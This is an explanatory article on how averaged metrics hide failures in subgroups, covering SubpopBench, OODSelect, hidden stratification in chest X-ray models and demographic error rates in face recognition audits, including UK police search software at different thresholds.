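Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced SubpopBench in *Change is Hard* (2023) to find out which problems existing methods solve. They compared 20 training algorithms on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records, including Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and the online comments from WILDS. For each algorithm and data set, they tried 16 random combinations of training settings, kept the best and repeated it three times. They trained over 10,000 models in total.

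To classify the data sets, they split an input $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label $y$, and an attribute $a$, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The left-hand factor depends only on the core features, which Yang and colleagues assume to behave the same way in training and in use. The middle factor shows how much the attribute favours a label, and the last is how common the label is. If the training data distort either of these two, the model learns the distortion. The researchers distinguish four cases:

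- Spurious correlation: the attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test data.
- Attribute imbalance: some values of the attribute are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalization: the test data contain values of the attribute that training never showed.

Real data sets often combine several kinds of subpopulation shift, so Yang and colleagues classified each data set by its dominant kind. When the groups were unknown, existing methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but improved it little under attribute imbalance and not at all under attribute generalization.

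A further experiment suggests why. The researchers split each network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. They trained one part on balanced data and the other in the ordinary way. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with ordinary training of both parts.

| Dominant shift | Balanced feature extractor | Balanced classifier |
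|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, ordinary training seems to learn adequate features but weight them badly, and training a new classifier on the same features can correct the weighting. If an attribute value never appears in the training data, there are no examples of it to rebalance.

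### Results without group labels

Most developers have no group labels, and Yang and colleagues treat this as the hardest and most realistic setting. In that setting, methods that need groups use the classes instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy for four methods, averaged over all 12 data sets and separately for four of those data sets. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, and Living17 has animal classes whose test images come from subtypes missing from the training data.

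| Method | Mean of 12 | Waterbirds | CheXpert | MultiNLI | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.9% | 69.1% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 27.7% |
| Training on CVaR | 57.8% | 75.5% | 50.2% | 48.2% | 27.3% |
| Group DRO, classes as groups | 64.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 31.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | 66.2% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 26.3% |

DFR, the method with the best mean, uses ordinary training and then retrains only the network's last layer on a balanced set of validation data. Its average lead over ordinary training is 6.3 points, but the lead varies widely across the 12 data sets. It gained 34 points on CheXpert, almost half of the total gain. It also gained between 10 and 20 points each on Waterbirds, CelebA and a second X-ray collection, and did worse than ordinary training on six of the others.

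CVaR is computed on a tail of high-loss items, which may not include the worst group. Training on it did worse overall than ordinary training, mainly because it scored 18 points lower on MultiNLI and 15 points lower on a set of hospital notes. It did better than ordinary training on Waterbirds and CheXpert.

Scores from the two suites are not directly comparable. On the same collection of online comments, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 56.0% in WILDS and 63.2% in SubpopBench. SubpopBench uses a larger language model, a different rule for picking the final model and about half as many test comments.

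### Picking a model by its worst class

Developers usually use validation scores to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. Yang and colleagues compared rules for making this decision when the validation data have no group labels. For each training run, they measured how far the worst-group test accuracy of the version each rule chose fell below that of the best version from the same run. The table gives the average shortfall in points.

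| Keep the version with the highest … | CheXpert | CelebA | MetaShift | Mean of 6 data sets | Mean of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 30.9 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| Macro average over classes | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

*Change is Hard* reports the figures of 15.0 and 1.8 for six data sets selected for its main text. The contrast is smaller over all twelve data sets in the appendix, where worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 rules on ten. The comparison is with a choice that nobody could make in practice, because it requires looking at the test results.

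Worst-class accuracy works because each group combines an attribute with a label, so the groups subdivide the classes. The worst group's accuracy therefore can't exceed the worst class's, and a version of the model that fails on a whole class must also fail on some group. Average accuracy can stay high despite such a failure on CheXpert, where one of the two answers is correct for about 90% of the images. In MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, the classes are nearly equal in size and the choice of rule hardly matters.

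The bound works in only one direction, because a model can do well on every class and still fail on a small group inside one of them. Blond men in CelebA are such a group, and the rule still lost 5 points there. A developer without group labels can use worst-class accuracy to avoid the worst choices, but not to measure how the model does on any particular group.

### Why precision can fall

Yang and colleagues also asked whether a model with high worst-group accuracy is good by other measures. When all items in a group have the same correct label, accuracy on the group is recall, the share of those items that the model labels correctly. Recall doesn't show how many other items the model gave that label by mistake, but precision does, because it is the share of items given a label that belong to it.

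Suppose two classifiers, C and D, each label the same 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. For simplicity, the toxic and the harmless comments are the only two groups.

| | C flags | C lets through | D flags | D lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (100) | 60 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless (900) | 18 | 882 | 90 | 810 |

C catches 60% of the toxic comments and lets through 98% of the harmless ones, so its worst-group accuracy is 60%. D scores 90% on both groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 90%. But only 90 of the 180 comments that D flags are toxic, a precision of 50%, compared with 60 of 78, or 77%, for C. D's average accuracy is also lower, at 90.0% compared with 94.2% for C.

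The cause is the difference in size between the groups. If $r$ is the recall on toxic comments, $f$ the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags and $p$ the share of comments that are toxic, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

When $f$ rises from 2% to 10%, accuracy on harmless comments drops by only 8 points and the minimum doesn't change. But there are nine harmless comments for every toxic one, and false alarms rise from 18 to 90. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, D's precision would be 90%.

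The same thing happens in the benchmark. These results are from the setting with group labels in training and validation. "Worst precision" is the lowest precision of any class, not of any group.

| Data set and method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst precision | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary training | 62.6% | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% | 91.4% |
| Online comments, ordinary training | 63.7% | 57.8% | 85.4% |
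| Online comments, group DRO | 70.6% | 49.6% | 81.8% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 69.1% | 60.7% | 84.1% |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 91.0% | 77.5% | 92.3% |

On CelebA, group DRO correctly identifies many more of the blond men, but almost four in ten of the faces it labels blond are not blond. Calibration also worsens, with the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy growing from 3.3 to 8.0 points.

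The trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision does not always hold, as the Waterbirds result shows, so Yang and colleagues overstate it when they call it fundamental. A method lowers precision when it finds more of a rare class mainly by applying that label more often. On Waterbirds, however, relying on backgrounds caused false alarms, because a model that does so labels landbirds on water as waterbirds. Removing that reliance raised recall, precision and average accuracy together. Because the effect on precision depends on the data set, worst-group accuracy should be reported with precision wherever false alarms matter, as in medical diagnosis, which Yang and colleagues single out, and comment moderation.

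### Tabular models in 2026

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports the same gap between average and worst-group results in TabPFN, a newer type of model pretrained on artificial tables of data. TabPFN predicts the label of a new row by comparing it with labelled rows, and the weight it puts on each labelled row counts as a vote for that row's label. In a simulation with four groups, two of which together made up 90% of the training rows, the macro average over groups was about 66% and worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

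For a typical row from a large group, 97% of the weight went to labelled rows of the same group. For a typical row from a small group, the share was only 23%, so its predicted label depended mostly on other groups. Kim and colleagues kept the network's features fixed and retrained only the component that sets these weights (8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model), using a version of group DRO that infers the groups by clustering. The same-group share rose to 56% for small groups and fell to 64% for large ones. On five real tabular benchmarks, they report substantially higher worst-group accuracy on average than for the unmodified model, with a competitive macro average. This fits the SubpopBench finding that, under some shifts, the features are good enough and the last step needs correcting.

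## Chest X-rays from a new hospital: failures in unlabelled groups

Calculating worst-group accuracy requires a group label on every test item. A hospital that buys a program for reading chest X-rays rarely has labels for everything that could affect accuracy, such as the type of scanner or the treatment a patient has already had. It may know only the program's average accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training images. The best argument for relying on that average is "accuracy on the line", the finding that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data also tend to have higher accuracy on data from new sources.

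### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on data from the same source as its training data (in-distribution) and on data from a different source (out-of-distribution), such as newly collected photographs or satellite images from later years. When they plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, the points often fell close to a straight line. The line was straightest after a probit transform, which applies the inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the cumulative normal distribution to each accuracy and so stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

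The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on the new data among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a re-collected version of it. For the land-use task from WILDS, where the researchers scored models by their accuracy in the worst world region, the figure was 98.4% across 162 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. Models usually lost accuracy on the new data but kept their order. Where this holds, Miller and colleagues write, the best model for the new setting can be chosen by picking the best one on the familiar test set.

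They explain the line with a simplified case. Items of two classes, $y = \pm 1$, have features that follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. In the new data, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has an accuracy of $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$ on the familiar data. Substituting the new mean and standard deviation gives

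$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a line with the same slope for every model. The second depends on how closely the model's weights align with the direction of the change. A random direction in a large number of dimensions $d$ is almost at right angles to any given set of weights, so the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the change affects a feature that the models rely on, as when birds appear on unfamiliar backgrounds, the second term can be large and differ from model to model.

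Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own result. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored from about 50% to 95% on the new ones. They say explicitly that researchers should not work only on accuracy on familiar data.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy on new data sometimes fell as accuracy on familiar data rose. This happened on Camelyon17 and on four of five other data sets, including Waterbirds. They think earlier studies missed the pattern because of the models those studies compared. When they kept only models trained for the same number of passes through the data and plotted them all together, the pattern disappeared from their own Camelyon17 results.

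### How OODSelect picks the images

The line may hold for a whole test set but fail for part of it. Suppose we test three models on 1,000 new images, 300 of which differ from the rest in some unrecorded way.

| Model | Familiar images | 700 ordinary new images | 300 other new images | All 1,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| Q | 80% | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| R | 90% | 90% | 40% | 75% |

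The models keep their order on the new images as a whole, but their order is reversed on the 300. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such subsets without group labels. It works as follows:

1. Train $N$ models on the same familiar data and measure the accuracy $a_i$ of each model $i$ on familiar items held back from training.
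2. Test every model on $d$ new items. Record the answers in a matrix $Z$, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ gets item $j$ right and 0 if it does not.
3. Represent a choice of $S$ items by a selection vector $s$, with a 1 for each chosen item and a 0 for every other. The accuracy of model $i$ on the chosen items is then $b_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j$.
4. Look for the selection that makes the correlation between the two accuracies, after the probit transform, as low as possible.

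There are far too many possible selections to try them all. The researchers therefore let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjust the values step by step to reduce

$$\text{corr}\big(\Phi^{-1}(a),\, \Phi^{-1}(b(s))\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where the second term keeps the size of the selection close to $S$. They repeat the search for different sizes and recommend using the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

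A search this flexible could find items that the better models in one particular collection just happen to get wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues use 60% of the models to select the items, 20% to choose among versions of the selection, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations they report.

### X-rays, wildlife photographs and sketches

The researchers trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormal finding, using four public collections, including CheXpert, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. On all of these images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.86. On a chosen subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total), it was −0.60, though the paper's appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size. The correlation was between −0.97 and −0.99 for subsets of 10,000 to 30,000 images and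 reached zero at about 60,000.

The correlation is positive across the whole test set, so the better models must have done much better on the remaining 16,433 images. The overall trend therefore comes from a minority of the images.

The table compares this result with results on two other image tasks, using numbers from the appendix. The wildlife photographs come from a camera site absent from the training data. PACS contains pictures of the same seven kinds of object in four styles, and the test uses the sketches. The controls are random subsets and the images that the models most often got wrong, each the same size as the subset OODSelect chose.

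| | Chest X-rays | Wildlife photographs | PACS sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 1,800 | 2,980 | 2,804 |
| Correlation, all new images | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Images chosen by OODSelect | 55,000 (77%) | 1,500 (25%) | 250 (6%) |
| Correlation, chosen images | −0.46 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Correlation, random images | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Correlation, most-missed images | 0.84 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
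| Rank correlation, chosen images | −0.32 | −0.54 | 0.35 |

The subset of wildlife photographs includes infrared pictures and animals behind obstacles, while the images left out include bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. For PACS, even the small subset is doubtful because its rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models and so gives little weight to outliers, is positive. Similarly, a subset of 60,000 from one Camelyon17 hospital's slides has a correlation of −0.62 but a rank correlation of 0.28. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, which is true for the chest X-rays but not for every data set.

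These correlations describe a tendency across many models and are weak evidence about any one of them. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets for PACS and the chest X-rays, which the researchers chose because the correlation was still −0.3 or lower. At a correlation of −0.46, accuracy on familiar data accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy on the subset. The best model on familiar data is therefore likely to be below average on the subset, but it need not be the worst.

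### What the controls rule out

OODSelect searches for a negative correlation, so finding one is not surprising. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets, as in the whole test set, so the reversal does not come simply from using fewer images. The reversal also appeared in held-out models, so it is not specific to the models used in the search. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected images using some network families and tested on others, the correlation for the X-rays weakened but remained negative.

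The test of most-missed images checks whether OODSelect merely collects images that are hard for every model. Salaudeen and colleagues say that the correlation on such images is near zero. For X-rays, it is exactly zero on small sets, but −0.44 on the 7,500 most-missed images and 0.84 on the 55,000 most-missed. Difficult images therefore show some of the same reversal, but difficulty does not explain all of it, since OODSelect reached −0.98 with 7,500 images.

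None of the controls rules out labelling errors. Suppose an X-ray shows disease but is labelled "no finding". A better model is more likely to recognise the disease and so be marked wrong. Accuracy on such images falls as models improve, so OODSelect would pick them. They need not be among the most-missed images, because weaker models often agree with the wrong label. Errors in the data can also affect the models themselves. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on familiar and new data negatively correlated.

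One result counts against label errors as the main explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that link images and text and had not been trained on these tasks. Among these models, accuracy on the familiar X-rays and accuracy on the chosen subsets had a correlation of at least 0.94. If most of the chosen images were mislabelled, the better models should have done worse on them. The researchers warn, however, that these models may have seen the public images during their original training.

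It is also unclear whether the 55,000 X-rays form a group in any useful sense. Salaudeen and colleagues call the subsets semantically coherent, and report that the better models did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) and an enlarged central chest area. But one pleural category makes up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full test set, a modest difference. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than expected by chance, but that shows only that the search repeatedly selects the same images. The researchers also asked language and vision models to describe what the chosen images had in common. The descriptions were unreliable, and those for one set of everyday photographs included "x-ray or radiographic".

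OODSelect produces a list of images but no rule for recognising others like them. The list was tested on new models, not new patients, so a hospital could not use it to tell whether its next patient is at risk. The experiment does show that a strong overall correlation can coexist with a reversal on a large part of the data. In the conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the line "can be" a result of aggregation, which their evidence supports better than the "is often" in another version of the paper.

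In a related paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that if accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data, the new data do not contain the kind of change that makes a shortcut harmful. Such a benchmark can still help in choosing a model for similar data, but it is a poor test of whether a model relies on shortcuts.

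### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" to mean that a class contains unlabelled groups on which a model may perform very differently. One of their examples is a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to recognise 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

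A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. He then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

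| Test images | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All collapsed lungs | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The model ranked a pair of images wrongly 23% of the time when the collapsed lung had no drain and 6% of the time when it did. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. A warning is most useful for untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

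Someone reading through a model's mistakes has to notice a pattern, and can easily miss rare groups. The alternative is to choose the groups in advance and label them, which takes a great deal of a specialist's time. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures. It found only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures in the neck of the femur.

The researchers also found that label quality can differ between groups. In MURA, a collection of X-rays of bones and joints labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the original labels marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of degenerative joint disease cases. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease. A low score for a hidden group can therefore come partly from the labels, a problem that also affects the images chosen by OODSelect.

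### Letting a program look for the groups

Automatic group discovery replaces some of the specialist's work with a search for similar images that have a high error rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the list of numbers that the network produces for each image just before its final decision. Within one class, they used k-means clustering to group images with similar numbers into two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they compared clusters of more than 100 images and kept the two with the largest difference in error rate. They then chose the pair whose centres were farthest apart. A person still has to look at the images and work out what distinguishes the two clusters.

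On the collapsed lungs, the method would have pointed a reader to the chest drains, which appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It failed on MURA, where the model does much better on images with metal implants and much worse on images of degenerative disease, because the two clusters contained similar shares of each. Implants appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%.

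Clustering can find only differences that the network's internal representation of an image preserves. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the task, such as differences in how an image was taken. Those differences may cause errors. Existing records cannot fully replace clustering because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes, clinically relevant failures do not always follow the recorded attributes.

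### Choosing groups for measurement and for training

An evaluator who does have labels can still split the data by the wrong attribute. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, using four data sets that they rearranged to contain a known shortcut. In their chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was a pacemaker. Half of the training images came from each sex. Fluid and a pacemaker were both present or both absent in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of those of the other, so a model that looked only for a pacemaker would be right at those rates.

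The table gives an ordinarily trained model's results on data with the same mix as the training set and on a balanced test set, where pacemakers are uncorrelated with the disease.

| | Training mix | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 89.8% | 65.9% |
| Gap between the sexes | 11.6 points | 5.2 points |
| Gap between patients with and without a pacemaker | 5.8 points | 22.0 points |

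On familiar data, accuracy differs more between the sexes than between patients with and without pacemakers, although the model's problem is that it uses the pacemaker as a shortcut. Reporting accuracy by sex shows a real difference but doesn't identify the cause. Splitting by pacemaker alone does little better on familiar data, because each group mixes patients for whom the shortcut works with patients for whom it fails. Grouping patients by both pacemaker and label separates them, as Sagawa and colleagues did with attribute and label for Waterbirds.

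Alloula and colleagues then asked which groups to use when training a better model. They kept the evaluation groups fixed and varied the groups used by four training methods, across 306 models. The next table gives accuracy on the worse of the two groups defined by the second attribute (sex, for the X-rays). Each figure is an average over the four data sets and two methods, group DRO and equal sampling of groups.

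| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| Second attribute | 69.4% |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% |
| Shortcut, second attribute and label | 79.2% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
| Shortcut and label, with errors in half the group labels | 74.1% |

Training on the groups that showed the gap did not close it, and the X-ray example shows why. The two sexes are already equally common, and fluid is equally common in both, so weighting the sexes equally changes nothing and the pacemaker still predicts fluid well within each sex. Grouping by pacemaker and label gives more weight to the images in which the shortcut fails. Four in five of those images come from one sex, which explains why adding sex to the groups helps a little more.

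Splitting the useful groups into smaller random parts made almost no difference (77.8%), and the methods still worked when a moderate number of group labels were wrong. Grouping by an irrelevant attribute did more damage than drawing the right groups imprecisely. The experiments cover only shortcuts that stop working, and the researchers knew the shortcut because they had built it into the data. The researchers do not suggest changing the groups used for evaluation. They recommend that developers who do not know the cause of a gap study the model's errors before choosing groups for training.

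## Face recognition: reporting results group by group

Photo collections used to audit face recognition software often record each person's sex and age, and sometimes their ethnicity, so auditors seldom have to search for hidden groups. It is harder to decide which kind of error to count and how close a match the software should require. Audits since 2018 have found gaps between groups that appear, vanish or reverse depending on these two choices.

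### Four groups of faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's, an easier task than recognising a particular person. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test collection and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The new collection is roughly balanced by gender and skin type, which together define four groups.

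IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of all the faces. Its error rate was 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, 7.1% for lighter-skinned women, 12.0% for darker-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A breakdown by gender alone would have shown 20.3% for women, and one by skin type alone 22.4% for darker faces, both well below the rate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's and Face++'s programs also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% and 34.5%.

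An overall error rate on the older collections would have hidden much of the gap between lighter and darker faces. IBM's error rate was 3.2% on lighter faces and 22.4% on darker ones. If those rates held on the two older collections, its overall error rate would have been about 7% on one and 6% on the other.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% at IBM, 4.1% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that publishing results by company name contributed to the improvement. However, both audits used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may be specific to those images.

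### Why false matches vary more than missed matches

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two photographs of one person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers 189 mostly commercial algorithms and 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

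False match rates vary more between groups than missed match rates do. One reason is that false matches come mainly from the likeness of the faces themselves. They occur even in pristine photographs, according to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's page of current results. Another reason is the position of the threshold. In its latest table, updated in March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003. If the scores of different people follow a normal distribution, that threshold lies about 4 standard deviations above the mean. If scores in one group run half a standard deviation higher, the group's false match rate is about 0.0002, roughly seven times the overall rate. For missed matches, if the overall rate is 1% and same-person scores in one group run half a standard deviation lower, the group's rate is 3.4%. The same shift in scores therefore multiplies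 the rate of a rarer error by more.

Police searches compare one photograph with a whole database, which gives many chances for a false match. At a rate of 0.00003 per pair, a search of 180,000 images would return about five false matches. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports NIST's results for searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. False positives were more frequent for African American women, but not with every algorithm, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

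Overall error rates have since become very low. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* reported in February 2026 that the 16 algorithms at the top of NIST's leaderboard missed fewer than 1% of matches with false positives held at 0.3%. These overall rates do not rule out a much higher error rate in one group.

### A police search tool at five thresholds

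UK police can search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for the face of an unknown suspect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the search software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men.

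In 3,513 searches the person was in the database, and the hit rate is the share of these that returned the right person. In another 3,914 the person was absent, and the false positive rate is the share of these that returned anybody with a score above the threshold.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 99.9% of the searches. The three exceptions were a White woman, a Black woman and a Black man, so an audit using only this result would have found no gap between groups. But without a threshold, every search for someone who is not in the database returns wrong candidates. The table shows the results at five thresholds.

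| Threshold | Hit rate, all | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The Conversation gives a single figure of 99% for police database searches and says that tests do not support the concern about non-white faces. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software also has a 99% hit rate, but its false positive rate is 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for White people. The 5.5% is an average of two very different rates, 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

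The size of the gap depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At 0.80, the rate for Black people is more than 130 times the rate for White people, but the difference is only about 5 points. At 0.70, the ratio is only 4.4, but the difference is 39 points. The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise, because the standard error of the 0.04% rate for White people is as large as the rate itself. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points.

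At a threshold of 0.90 there are no false positives in any group, but the hit rates differ: 97.9% for Asian, 91.3% for White and 86.9% for Black people. Black men now have the lowest rate, at 83.0%. The worst-off group therefore changes with the threshold and the type of error. A missed match mainly hinders the investigation, while a false positive can make someone in the database a suspect.

The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top wrong candidate. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each combination of ethnicity and gender, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were White men. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match police arrests, the shares became 9% and 29%. It concludes that the mix of people the police search for can affect these shares more than bias in the algorithm does. The algorithm's effect is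 still large, since Black women make up only about 1% of those arrests and White men 69%. The shares would differ in a real archive, which does not hold equal numbers of photographs from each group.

### What the police and the government did

The police learned of the gap in 2024 and raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which covers a 2026 police inspectorate report, says the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables of the change in November 2024. Later that month, the council lowered the threshold again after feedback from forces. The forces had complained that the more accurate setting produced fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

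The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only a year later, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office released the test results in December 2025, when it opened a consultation on new law.

The inspectorate could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to wrongful arrests. It found that some investigators acted on matches without corroborating them, and that forces often lacked the records to judge how well the searches worked. Forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objects that the police still use the algorithm at biased settings.

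The UK government's plans for police facial recognition include a specific law and an independent body that can pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police forces would also have to show independent test evidence that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. The Home Office intends to make a replacement algorithm from Idemia available in 2027, and says independent testing found it free of bias.

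### A perfect score

The evidence for that description is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). On the same volunteers' photographs, Idemia's software made no errors at any threshold between 3052 and 3981. (Each algorithm has its own scale of scores.)

The gaps between groups return outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive rate is 5% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. At 7727, the hit rate is 98.3% for Asian men and 90.2% for Black women. The police therefore avoid these gaps only if they keep the threshold inside the range, and with the current software they have already lowered a threshold once to get more matches.

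The volunteers' photographs are also good, while crime scene images vary in quality, and the laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for this. Zero errors among 60 Black women would not be surprising even if the true rate were fairly high. If 5% of Black women had a lookalike in the database, a sample of 60 would include no such women about one time in 20. The wide gap between the scores of same-person and different-person pairs is better evidence than the lack of errors.

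The laboratory calls a system equitable if there is no variation between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned. The second criterion is easier to meet in a small test than in a large one. At the 2010 threshold, the differences between the six ethnicity and gender groups are just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068), although the rate for Black women is almost three times the rate for White women.

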